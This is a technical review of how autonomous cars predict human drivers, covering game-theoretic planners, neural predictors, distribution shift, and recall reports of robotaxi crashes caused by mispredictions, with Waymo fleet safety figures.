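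The comparison favours the reward-based model because, at this stage, its assumptions about the human were exactly right. Swamy and colleagues add that the reward-based model could have become stuck in the same way if it had started with different weights and had no recorded reactions to learn from. Recordings of people merging in front of each other might also have given the network the data it lacked.

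In this task the network's error delayed the car. The opposite error, expecting every driver to brake, would be dangerous and slow to correct. If 2 drivers in 1,000 respond too late, the car would complete about 500 merges on average before it met one of them and had evidence that the prediction was wrong.

### Altered drivers, and wrong predictions that helped

Real drivers will not match the assumptions of a reward-based model, so Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated human in eight ways. Besides halving the control limits, they included a driver who saw other cars only within a double cone with a 45° angle, one who planned a single step ahead, and one who drove slowly and stopped at once if a car came within two car lengths behind. An aggressive driver tried to get into the space in front of the automated car. Another driver swerved away when the automated car angled towards their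 lane, one disliked cars in their blind spot, and one judged distance differently to the side than ahead.

When the models could learn from the altered drivers, the reward-based model performed better at first. The network eventually matched it in most cases but did not surpass it. In a separate test, the researchers fitted both models to the original driver and then used them with the altered ones, and the reward-based model generally did better. The short-sighted and panicking drivers, like the one with halved control limits, drove slowly enough to leave the gap open. The reward-based model kept predicting that the driver would make room, and the merge worked, sometimes with a higher reward than before. The slower driving gave the network unfamiliar inputs, and its predictions got worse.

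Someone reading a phone responds late, but none of the eight drivers does. If the cone points straight ahead and lanes are 3.5 m wide, the driver with the 45° view is no substitute, because that driver sees a car in the next lane once it is more than about 8.5 m ahead, and so would see a car merging 15 m ahead throughout the merge. If the driver were looking down, a model that always predicts room for the merge would cause a crash that the network's tendency to wait would prevent.

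The results also depend on how useful the predictions were, which can differ from how accurate they were. With the aggressive driver, the reward-based model's false prediction was useful only because it happened to offset the planner's short horizon. Merging was the best choice over the whole run but not over the five steps the planner considered, so a more accurate prediction would have made the planner wait. Swamy and colleagues do not expect such luck in general, and think that networks will usually perform better if they have enough data of the right kind.

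How much a predictor's accuracy matters depends on the task. In an earlier version of the experiment, the automated car came up behind the human driver to get them to move aside. Almost any prediction led to the right plan in that task, so the researchers designed the merge, which required a more accurate model.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the link between prediction and planning in three newer driving networks. They trained simple classifiers to read a vehicle's expected future position from a network's internal values, then changed those values to correct a wrong expectation or to create a conflict with the car's path. The car's own expected path changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error in simulation, and 40 of 64 for a multi-vehicle predictor. Corrections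 often restored a sensible plan, but some plans had been reasonable despite the wrong prediction. Only 34 of the cases tested a correction, and the researchers read the resulting plans from the network without testing them in driving.

### Larger models and datasets since 2025

Scale improves average performance. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks with up to 118 million parameters, and both prediction loss and failures in closed-loop tests fell steadily as they used more computation. They count a failure when the car collides or makes much more or less progress than the human driver did, but they give no separate figure for rare behaviour by other agents. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) had found that more data kept improving the fit to human driving, but that closed-loop driving eventually stopped improving. The disagreement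 may come from differences in the networks and tests. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, adding rare scenarios brought large gains in the 2024 work, which suggests that the choice of data matters as well as its volume.

Some evidence suggests that more training data helps predictors on unfamiliar roads. In *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the widely used networks Wayformer and MTR performed well on datasets they were not trained on, which the paper attributes to sufficient training data. However, a new dataset mainly tests new places, and most of its drivers probably behave in familiar ways.

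Predictors still do worse in tests built around unfamiliar situations. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) withheld from training certain combinations of the car's own situation and the traffic around it. A leading predictor did 5.0 percent worse on these combinations in one setting and 14.7 percent worse in a harder one. Changes to the network and its training cut the gaps to 2.8 and 11.5 percent.

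Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison across model sizes in *ControlledShifts*. They scored about 45,000 recorded scenes for safety relevance, withheld the top 15 percent, and trained five predictors on the rest. In the table, final error is the final displacement error of the best of six predicted paths. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path.

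| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | Final error, familiar → withheld scenes | Collision rate, familiar → withheld scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with no map or other vehicles | 0.6 | 10.96 → 11.29 m | 4.9 → 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 2.76 → 3.35 m | 2.2 → 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | 3.83 → 4.14 m | 6.4 → 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 | 2.11 → 2.36 m | 5.2 → 6.6% |
| MTR (reduced) | 27.2 | 3.19 → 3.52 m | 5.5 → 7.0% |

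The average collision rate rose by 26 percent on the withheld scenes, while final error rose by 11 percent. Wayformer had the lowest final error, but its predicted paths collided with other road users more often than those of the baseline, which receives no information about them. AutoBot, the smallest of the four full predictors, had the lowest collision rate, although its rate rose by the largest proportion. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per test and on a fraction of the data available to a company such as Waymo, so small differences in the table mean little. A scene can also be risky even when everyone in it behaves normally.

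Jeon and colleagues found that, with more data, the networks trained by imitation and by trial and error became better at ignoring distant vehicles but still did not single out nearby vehicles that were coming closer. In runs that ended in a collision, the other vehicle stood out in the networks' internal predictions only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. Runs that end in collisions are more likely to involve late detection, so they do not show how often the networks detect danger in time.

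## How game-theoretic models come to expect too much cooperation

In the simulated merge that Swamy and colleagues used, the reward-based model kept predicting that the human driver would make room, even when it was a poor model of that driver. This is partly because the planner used the model in a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which the car always leads by committing to a plan and the driver then adapts to it.

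### The leader-follower planner

Let u_R be the sequence of steering and acceleration commands that the car is considering, and u_H the driver's sequence. R_R and R_H are the total rewards of the car and the driver over the planning horizon. For each candidate u_R, the planner first works out the driver's best response:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(u_R, u_H), searching over u_H

Here argmax means the sequence that gives the highest value. The planner then picks the plan that scores best once the driver has responded:

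u_R* = argmax R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)), searching over u_R

The planner has to run a separate search over the driver's actions for each candidate plan. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning this way took roughly four times as long as planning against a fixed, naive prediction.

The driver in these equations takes the car's plan as given and chooses the best response to it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes this as a simplification, along with the assumption that the car knows the driver's cost function. Real drivers also try to influence the car, which a pure follower never does. For instance, they may speed up to close a gap before the car can merge.

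### The gradient and the driver who has not seen the car

Planners of this kind usually start from one plan and adjust it repeatedly in the direction that raises the car's reward. The gradient gives that direction:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the car's plan while the driver's actions stay the same. The rest is the influence term. Its first factor, ∂u_H*/∂u_R, is the change in the driver's best response when the car changes its plan, which is the planner's prediction of how far the driver will yield. The other factor, ∂R_R/∂u_H, is how much the car's reward changes with the driver's actions.

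In the motorway example, suppose the car can choose the gap x, in metres, at which it moves left in front of the other driver. The modelled driver responds after 1.0 s and then brakes just hard enough to end up 2 m behind the car. With a speed difference of 5 m/s, the driver closes 5 m before braking, so the required braking is:

braking = 5² / (2(x − 7))

This is 1.6 m/s² for a gap of 15 m and 2.5 m/s² for a gap of 12 m. If the driver's braking stayed the same, each metre off the initial gap would take a metre off the final one. The influence term offsets this loss because the modelled driver brakes harder, so the predicted final gap is 2 m whatever the initial gap. If the safety penalty depends only on the final gap, cutting in closer doesn't increase the penalty until the driver's brakes reach their limit.

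A driver who is reading a phone does the same thing whichever plan the car chooses, so ∂u_H*/∂u_R is zero for this driver. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2023) defines a car as directly influencing a driver only if the driver's response has a non-zero gradient with respect to the car's state. In practice the gradient may be slightly above zero, since the driver may notice movement in peripheral vision, and it rises once they look up. At a closing speed of 5 m/s and with a response time of 2.5 s, the driver closes 12.5 m before braking. If the car cut in 12 m ahead because the model predicted that a safe 2 m gap would remain, the driver would hit it at the full 5 m/s.

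Shrinking the influence term by 5 percent because 5 percent of drivers are distracted would only model a driver who yields slightly less than an attentive one, which repeats the mistake of planning for the mean response time. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) instead gives its agent model separate modes, including a focused driver who makes room for a merging car and a distracted one who does not. The model then includes drivers who fail to yield, but the planner still has to infer which mode a given driver is in.

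### Where the assumptions fail

The driver in the leader-follower model knows the car's plan. Suppose the car plans to keep its lane for one more second and then move left. The modelled driver can start braking now, whereas a real driver sees only a car going straight. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider this assumption hardly realistic except over very short horizons.

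Even an attentive driver probably predicts only roughly what the car will do. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) draws on research suggesting that people recognise a general pattern, such as merging or staying in lane, and predict from that. Its network sorts recent movements into a small number of patterns, and in an initial user study the network's output matched participants' own predictions more closely than existing methods did. If people do predict this way, a driver who thinks the car is staying in its lane may not brake until the car is clearly leaving it.

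The model also assumes the driver optimises. Many planners relax this assumption with the noisy choice rule based on exp(β × value), but that rule makes mistakes exponentially rarer as the value lost grows. Suppose failing to brake is worth 101 units less to the driver than braking. With β = 1, the modelled driver fails to brake about once in 10⁴⁴ encounters. Lowering β to 0.03 raises the rate to about 5 percent, but the same driver would then choose almost at random between options that differ by 2 units, and brake for no reason nearly half the time. A distracted driver's mistakes do not become rarer as the danger grows, because the driver is unaware of the danger.

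A best response is also only the best of the actions the model includes. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, note that researchers have studied how drivers on the main road yield to a merging car, but have paid less attention to those who change lane instead. They recorded merges on US highways with roadside laser sensors to fit models of both reactions. If the modelled driver can only brake or hold speed, the planner will not foresee that driver changing lane into the space the planner wants to use.

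The car and the driver may plan over different lengths of time. Suppose the car moves left at 20 m/s, 60 m in front of a driver doing 35 m/s, so that they would collide in 4 s. A driver who plans 4 s ahead brakes at once and needs to decelerate at only 1.9 m/s². A driver who plans 2 s ahead doesn't brake until the gap is 30 m, and then needs 3.75 m/s². Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes similar short-sightedness when people take an object from a robot. They may choose the grip most comfortable at that moment, even if it forces them to twist an arm or change grip later. When the robot's model included this tendency, the robot could hold the object so that the immediately comfortable grip also worked later. A planner can therefore allow for a short horizon if its designers know about it.

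Finally, the driver may not value avoiding a crash in the way the reward function describes. Siebinga and colleagues used a penalty that depends on the distance to another vehicle. A person who changed lane near other traffic often entered the penalised area, and the fitting procedure could fit this behaviour only by giving the penalty a low weight. When the resulting model drove in the same scene, it stayed in its lane, where the penalty was lower, and ran into the slower vehicle ahead. The model understated how much a careful driver cares about avoiding a collision, but a model can also overstate this, and the planner then predicts that the driver will leave it more room than they actually will.

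### Equilibria and limited-depth reasoning

Designers could stop assuming a fixed leader and look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side would gain by changing only its own plan. The merge shows why an equilibrium does not determine what the driver will do. In the table, the first number in each cell is the car's reward and the second is the driver's.

| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
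|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 2, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the car merges, the driver does better by braking, and if the driver brakes, the car does better by merging, so this pair of actions is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for the car to wait while the driver holds speed, and the rewards alone do not determine which one the driver has in mind. Dragan lists this as one of three reasons not to model people as solving the full game. The others are that solving it is intractable for realistic driving and is a poor model of everyday human decisions.

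The leader-follower planner resolves the ambiguity in the car's favour. It predicts that the driver will brake, so it merges for a reward of 2. If the driver moved first and held speed, the car's best response would be to wait. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) lets the designer decide whether the driver sees the car's action before choosing or both choose without seeing the other's action. The car gains from moving first only if the driver sees the move. A driver looking at a phone does not see it and may hold speed, in which case both receive −100.

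Limited-depth reasoning, often called level-k, replaces the equilibrium with a short chain of responses. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule, such as holding speed. A level-1 driver makes the best response to a level-0 driver, and a level-2 driver makes the best response to a level-1 driver, with higher levels defined the same way. In the table, a level-1 car waits if the level-0 driver holds speed. But if the chain starts with a level-0 car that always merges, the level-1 driver brakes and the level-2 car merges. The prediction therefore depends on an assumed starting rule that nobody observes directly.

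These models can represent a driver who ignores the car, since a level-0 driver holds speed whatever happens. But they usually treat a driver's level as lasting. A driver reading a message behaves like level 0 for two seconds and may then reason normally, so evidence about their level from a minute ago is of little use during the glance.

### The hierarchical game

Fisac and colleagues tried to plan several seconds ahead without assuming that the driver knows the automated car's plan. Their planner has two levels. The upper level covers 5 seconds in half-second steps and reduces the traffic to three quantities: the distance between the two vehicles along the road, their relative speed, and the automated car's position across the lanes. A fuller version includes the driver's position across the lanes as well.

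The planner divides these quantities into a grid, with about 74,000 points in the simpler version, and works backwards from the last step. At each point it considers every action the car could take, predicts the driver's noisy response to that action, and keeps the action with the best average result. This produces a table of the long-term value of every situation. The lower level plans only the next half second, using realistic vehicle dynamics, and adds the table's value for the situation expected at the end of it.

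At the upper level, the driver responds to the car's current position and action but does not know what the car will do three seconds later. The driver and the car can each influence the other as the encounter develops.

The researchers tested the planner against a simulated driver on a two-lane highway. When the planner's car started behind the driver in the adjacent lane, the lower level alone overtook but never merged, while the full planner overtook and merged in front. When the car started behind in the same lane, the lower level alone accelerated and then braked to stay behind. The simpler version of the full planner changed lanes and moved back in front of the driver, reaching 39.9 m/s (144 km/h), nearly 5 m/s above its target speed. The fuller version first drove up close behind to press the driver to move over, and changed lanes itself if that failed.

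A longer horizon alone did not produce the same result. Fisac and colleagues extended the lower level's horizon to 2 seconds and started its search from several different manoeuvres, but the car still failed to overtake. When the other driver held a slow 24 m/s, this planner kept predicting that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. The driver never did, and the car had to brake abruptly.

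The influence term caused a more serious failure. Fisac and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, in which the planner alternated between improving the car's plan and predicting the driver's path for that plan. When they put the term back, the car tried to merge before it had finished overtaking and collided with the driver's car. In other situations the term changed nothing, and because it also took a lot of computation, they preferred to omit it. Their planner was also more cautious when they assumed a less predictable driver. It overtook at β = 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3.

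The simulated driver accurately predicted the car's movement over the next half second, so these tests did not include a distracted driver. The upper level would also underestimate the probability of a long glance away from the road, because it samples the driver's response independently at each step. If the modelled driver has a 0.1 probability of failing to respond at each step, the probability of five failures in a row is 1 in 100,000, even though a single 2.5-second glance would cause all five.

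### Why optimisation selects model errors

The more plans a planner compares, the more its model tends to overrate the one it picks. If all the plans are equally good, the chosen plan is overrated on average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's error when there are ten plans, and by about 2.5 when there are a hundred. A gradient search examines far more plans than that, but similar plans have similar errors, so they add less to the overrating than the same number of unrelated plans would.

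Selection can also change which kind of manoeuvre the car makes. Suppose waiting has a true value of 0, which the planner predicts exactly because it depends little on the other driver. Five ways of merging each have a true value of −1, and the planner's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. In 58 percent of such situations (1 − 0.841⁵), at least one merge would appear better than waiting, and the planner would merge even though every merge is worse.

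In a leader-follower planner, the errors are unlikely to be independent, since all five merges may rely on the same false prediction that the driver will brake. There is then less to gain from choosing among them, but all five look too good, and replanning repeats the error until the driver's behaviour contradicts the prediction. The influence term strengthens the effect by steering the search towards plans that benefit most from the predicted yielding. The collision in the hierarchical planner's merge fits this explanation, though Fisac and colleagues did not test it separately.

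### What planners lose by ignoring influence

Setting the influence term to zero for everyone can make the planner too cautious. Suppose the car accelerates at 1 m/s² after entering the left lane. It needs 5 s to match the other driver's speed, and if that driver never responds, the gap shrinks by 12.5 m in that time. A planner that assumes no response can therefore accept the 15 m gap but must reject one of 10 m. In dense traffic with no gap longer than 10 m, it would wait behind the truck indefinitely. An attentive driver who brakes at 3 m/s² after 1.0 s would leave 3.5 m to spare in the 10 m gap. A driver who brakes equally hard but takes 2.5 s to respond would hit the car at about 1 m/s.

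Dragan reports that cars that treat people as obstacles may never merge on a highway, or may get stuck at four-way stops. In a driving-simulator study, a car that planned for people's best responses earned significantly more reward than one that treated them as obstacles. That reward measures the car's own objective, so the result is better evidence of efficiency than of safety. Siebinga and colleagues add that many such studies show participants a simple view of the road from above, with no physical sense of risk or motion.

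Game-theoretic planners can also be cautious. The planner in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022) estimates how much risk each driver accepts. In a merging scenario, it yielded to aggressive drivers and kept further away from them. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that considers several selected road users at once. The paper reports less unnecessary waiting and yielding than when the car plays a separate game with each road user, but only in simulations of an intersection.

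There is a strong case for modelling how a car's actions influence other drivers when those drivers are attentive and gaps are short, but this does not justify assuming that a particular driver will respond.

### Tests against real drivers

The 40 percent match that Siebinga and colleagues found came from a test that favoured the model. They took 5,581 lane changes to the left on German motorways and fitted a separate set of weights to each one. The fitting failed for 2,302. They then put each of the remaining 3,279 models back into the scene it had been fitted to, where the human driver had changed lane, and gave it perfect knowledge of where every neighbouring vehicle would go.

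| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, like the human driver | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another vehicle | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

When the model did change lane, it did so later than people, with an average time gap to the vehicle ahead of 0.85 s instead of 1.05 s. A planner using this model might overestimate other drivers' aggressiveness and become too cautious. If the model wrongly predicted that a driver would stay in lane, the planner's car might accelerate into danger. The planning horizon was only a fifth of a second, too short to include any benefit from joining a slow lane to pass a truck further ahead. A longer horizon might improve the results, but Siebinga and colleagues did not test one.

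This experiment measured how well the model imitates a driver changing lane. It did not measure ∂u_H*/∂u_R, because the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths and nobody varied their behaviour to see how the driver would react.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. Fifty people drove through a virtual intersection and met three kinds of automated car: one that always yielded, one that never did, and one that imitated human yielding. The researchers predicted each driver's acceleration from a weighted sum of both vehicles' positions over a three-second window, which ended half a second before the acceleration to allow for response time. The weights on the automated car's positions correspond to the influence term, and the method does not assume that drivers optimise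 anything.

Drivers responded differently to different kinds of automated car. In one scenario where the automated car went first, drivers braked when the yielding or human-like car was close, but accelerated when the car that never yielded was close, apparently because they expected that car to clear the intersection quickly. A model fitted to drivers' reactions to one style of automated car may therefore predict the wrong reaction to another.

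The fit is only weak evidence for the model. Broaddus and colleagues report squared errors below 1, out of a possible 4, in all 31 groups of trials. But acceleration runs from −1 to 1 on their scale, so a model that always predicted zero would never have a squared error above 1. The error was considerably lower than 1 in most groups, and the highest was 0.63. The fixed half-second delay also does not account for a driver who looks away.

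Large language models have not yet provided a validated alternative. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) put o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in control of a car in a simplified merging task and compared their driving with human data. The models reproduced some meaningful aspects of how people interact, but according to the paper, their validity is conditional and should be tested in richer scenarios.

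Across all scenarios in the intersection study, the human went ahead of the never-yielding car in 10 of 195 trials. The counts do not show whether those drivers misjudged the car, expected it to stop or arrived early. A planner that relied on every driver giving way would have been wrong in about one in 20 of these trials.

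## Crashes in which the automated car mispredicted another road user

The most detailed accounts of automated cars making wrong predictions on public roads are in recall reports. A US company that finds a safety defect in its driving software files one with NHTSA, even if it has already fixed every car with an update. Companies write these reports themselves, so outsiders can seldom check the explanation of what a car predicted.

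The accounts of the crashes below describe how the vehicles moved but not where the other driver was looking, and no one has confirmed that any of these drivers was distracted. The cases are therefore evidence about misprediction in general, though some of the drivers may have been distracted.

### Misjudging who would yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, stopped at the right-hand edge of its lane because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. A city bus was approaching from behind. Google said its car had predicted that the bus would yield, CBS News' *DMV* reported. The planner moved the car back towards the centre of the lane at less than 2 mph. The bus kept going at about 15 mph (24 km/h), and the car's left front touched the side of the bus.

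*Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes Google's accident report in full. Google's test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. The company accepted some responsibility and suggested that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. If so, the bus driver did not know the car's plan, whereas the leader-follower model assumes that other drivers know it.

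A wrong first prediction does not fully explain the collision, because replanning should have had time to correct it. According to Lincoln Daily News, the car struck the flexible joint in the middle of an articulated bus. If the joint was 9 m behind the front and the bus held its speed, the front had passed the point of contact about 1.3 s earlier. At under 2 mph, the car needed less than 15 cm to stop.

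An empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, collided with a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, without injuries. The car had edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, while the other driver stopped and fully yielded. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car in this situation would continue into the lane.

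Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph (64 km/h). A car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 32 m to stop from that speed, compared with 12.5 m from 25 mph. At the higher speed, the planner has to choose an action while the other car is still creeping forward, when it is hard to tell whether its driver is about to stop or pull out.

The company paused all its driverless cars and resumed operating on slower routes two days later. By 17 April it had updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles. The filing describes the remedy only as a software update.

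Drivers who yield and drivers who don't are both familiar, so these two crashes fit the first kind of distribution shift, in which the model has the right types of driver in the wrong proportions. Estimating separately how often buses yield could reduce Google's error. In Las Vegas, too much confidence in the prediction probably did as much harm as predicting the wrong outcome. A planner that gave both outcomes a substantial probability might have braked earlier and kept the car in its lane.

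### A speeding driver in a right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi unit, was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for right turns and buses. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) states that the software predicted this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. An emergency component, the reflexive planner, then braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other driver went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear.

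The speed was evidence against the predicted turn. At 40 mph, a right turn with a radius of 15 m requires a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to slow to roughly 25 mph first. The driver could still have done so when Cruise's software made its prediction, but the lane marking alone was a weak reason to expect it.

This case is harder to classify. Any agent model includes speed, so an unusually fast driver may only be outside the range in the data, which is the second kind of shift. But if the software assumed that every driver in a turn-only lane would turn, going straight was outside the modelled class. Cruise's argument that the lane "reasonably indicated" a right turn suggests that the lane weighed heavily in the prediction. The emergency braking did not protect against the error, because it relied on the same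 prediction.

Police found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in a turn-only lane. Cruise nevertheless stopped its cars from making such left turns and reduced the area they drove in, then released new software on 6 July. It concluded that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

Cruise also pointed out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. The software's prediction should be judged only against turns that involved a speeding car in a right-turn lane, and there can have been few of those. If there were ten, the software was wrong in one out of ten.

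### Vehicles that moved in two parts

The clearest example of behaviour outside the modelled class is a crash in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Unlike most moving vehicles, the pickup was not travelling in roughly the direction it faced. A Waymo car came up behind in the next lane and hit it. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collision to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the persistent mismatch between the directions the two vehicles faced.

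The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Two human drivers might make the same mistake, but cars in a fleet share an agent model, so if one car mispredicts an unusual vehicle, the next is likely to do the same. Waymo began updating its software nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

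On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus whose driver had done nothing unusual. The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, and as it moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front section from the car's view. The bus then slowed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The planner therefore started braking too late.

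The crash counts as a misprediction because the rear section of the bus was directly ahead, and the software could predict that it would keep moving even while it was slowing. Losing sight of the front section was a limit of detection. The crash is a poor example of distribution shift because Cruise's software release of 12 January caused it, not a change in how buses move. Cruise installed a fix on all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

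### Braking for collisions that were not coming

A planner can also cause a crash by overestimating danger. In San Francisco in April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. Zoox reported that its software wrongly predicted a collision and braked harder than necessary, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind.

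NHTSA investigated this pattern and found that Zoox's driving system had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved road users not protected by a car body, such as motorcyclists. NHTSA closed the investigation (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025) after Zoox filed a recall and presented data showing that a software update, installed by November 2024, had resolved the problem.

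These collisions come closest to the fourth kind of shift, in which the automated car's own policy changes what other people do. The motorcyclist may have expected a car in moving traffic to keep moving. The car braked unnecessarily because its software had wrongly predicted a conflict, and the braking created a real one. None of the filings shows other road users gradually adapting to an automated car's style of driving, which would be a clearer example.

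### Recalls and crashes with other causes

Most of the recalls that Waymo and Zoox filed in 2025 and 2026 for reasons other than misprediction concern failures to detect something or to follow a traffic rule. In May 2025, Zoox reported that a vehicle starting from a stop might lose track of a person lying beside it (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). Zoox issued another recall in July 2026 because smoke could confuse its robotaxis (Campbell, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, 2026). Until new software was ready, Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires (NHTSA, 2026).

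Zoox had also recalled software that made its cars cross lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes this fault, which was in the car's own path. Waymo's recalls in May and June 2026 covered cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes and cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better predictions of other drivers would have prevented few of these failures.

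A collision that led to a Waymo recall in November 2026 is a more borderline case of misprediction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that a police officer directed a Waymo car at an intersection and then passed out of its view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that the officer had told the car to stop, but the car moved off when the intersection looked clear and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. On that account, the car did not retain the officer's instruction and could not see the other vehicle, so the collision did not result from mispredicting that vehicle's movement.

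In other crashes, the automated car has little chance to respond. In April 2025, a cyclist in San Francisco swerved left into the path of a Zoox vehicle near the end of an intersection. Zoox (2025) states that its vehicle braked hard but that contact was unavoidable. That may be true from the moment the cyclist swerved, but the cyclist had set off before the light turned green, and a more cautious planner might have left more room in response.

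Waymo's school-bus recall is a reason to be cautious about fixes that companies have tested mainly themselves. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars had set off again while stopped buses were still flashing their lights. The company reported that it had updated every affected car by November 2025. A year later, according to CNA's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations had occurred after it. The recall does not show that the fixes for mispredictions failed, but when the triggering situation is rare, an absence of repeat crashes is weak evidence that a fix worked.

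### How often human drivers strike automated cars

Crowe reports that human error had caused all 17 crashes involving Google's cars by January 2016, over more than 1.3 million miles of driving since 2009. That figure is now only of historical interest. Waymo's headline figures for its current fleet count crashes regardless of fault and do not show the share in which a human driver ran into one of its cars.

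Two reports show that such crashes may involve an automated car that is not moving, though they are too few to establish a rate. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15159* (2026) describes a May 2026 collision in San Francisco between a passenger car and a Waymo car that had stopped for a queue. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15253* (2026) describes another Waymo car that had stopped in Phoenix to yield to cross traffic.

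Even a reliable rate would need careful interpretation. Counting crashes by who ran into whom would put the blame for the Zoox collision on the motorcyclist, although NHTSA found that the software had contributed to collisions of this kind. Crash reports can also be incomplete, as one of the four Zoox collisions did not meet the criteria of NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting.

### What fleet totals show about rare behaviour

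By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also publishes estimates for more serious crashes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others, so they are approximate.

| Type of crash | Fewer crashes | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
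|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | 185 | 1,026 |
| Airbag deployed | 357 | 82% | 78 | 435 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the reduction in serious crashes is less certain. With only three observed, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from 85 to 99 percent, even if the human figure is exact. One more serious crash would lower the estimate from 95 to 93 percent. Earlier estimates were 92 percent at 170 million miles, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026), and 94 percent at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). There were too few serious crashes to tell whether the driving improved in between.

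The totals also combine crashes from all causes. If mispredictions caused 10 of the 185 injury crashes and an update doubled that number to 20, the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 percent. Figures for one type of crash are more informative. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* cites a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that found 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections, where predicting other drivers is especially important. That low rate could still come from either good predictions or a planner that waits whenever it is unsure.

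Prediction errors can also go unnoticed when other drivers compensate for them. If a Waymo car merges because it predicts that the driver behind will brake, an attentive driver will usually do so, even if the gap was too short for a distracted one. The merge then adds to the crash-free mileage. Researchers can't measure the risk from late responses using mileage alone. They would need to know how many times the cars moved into gaps that required another driver to respond, and how often that driver responded late.

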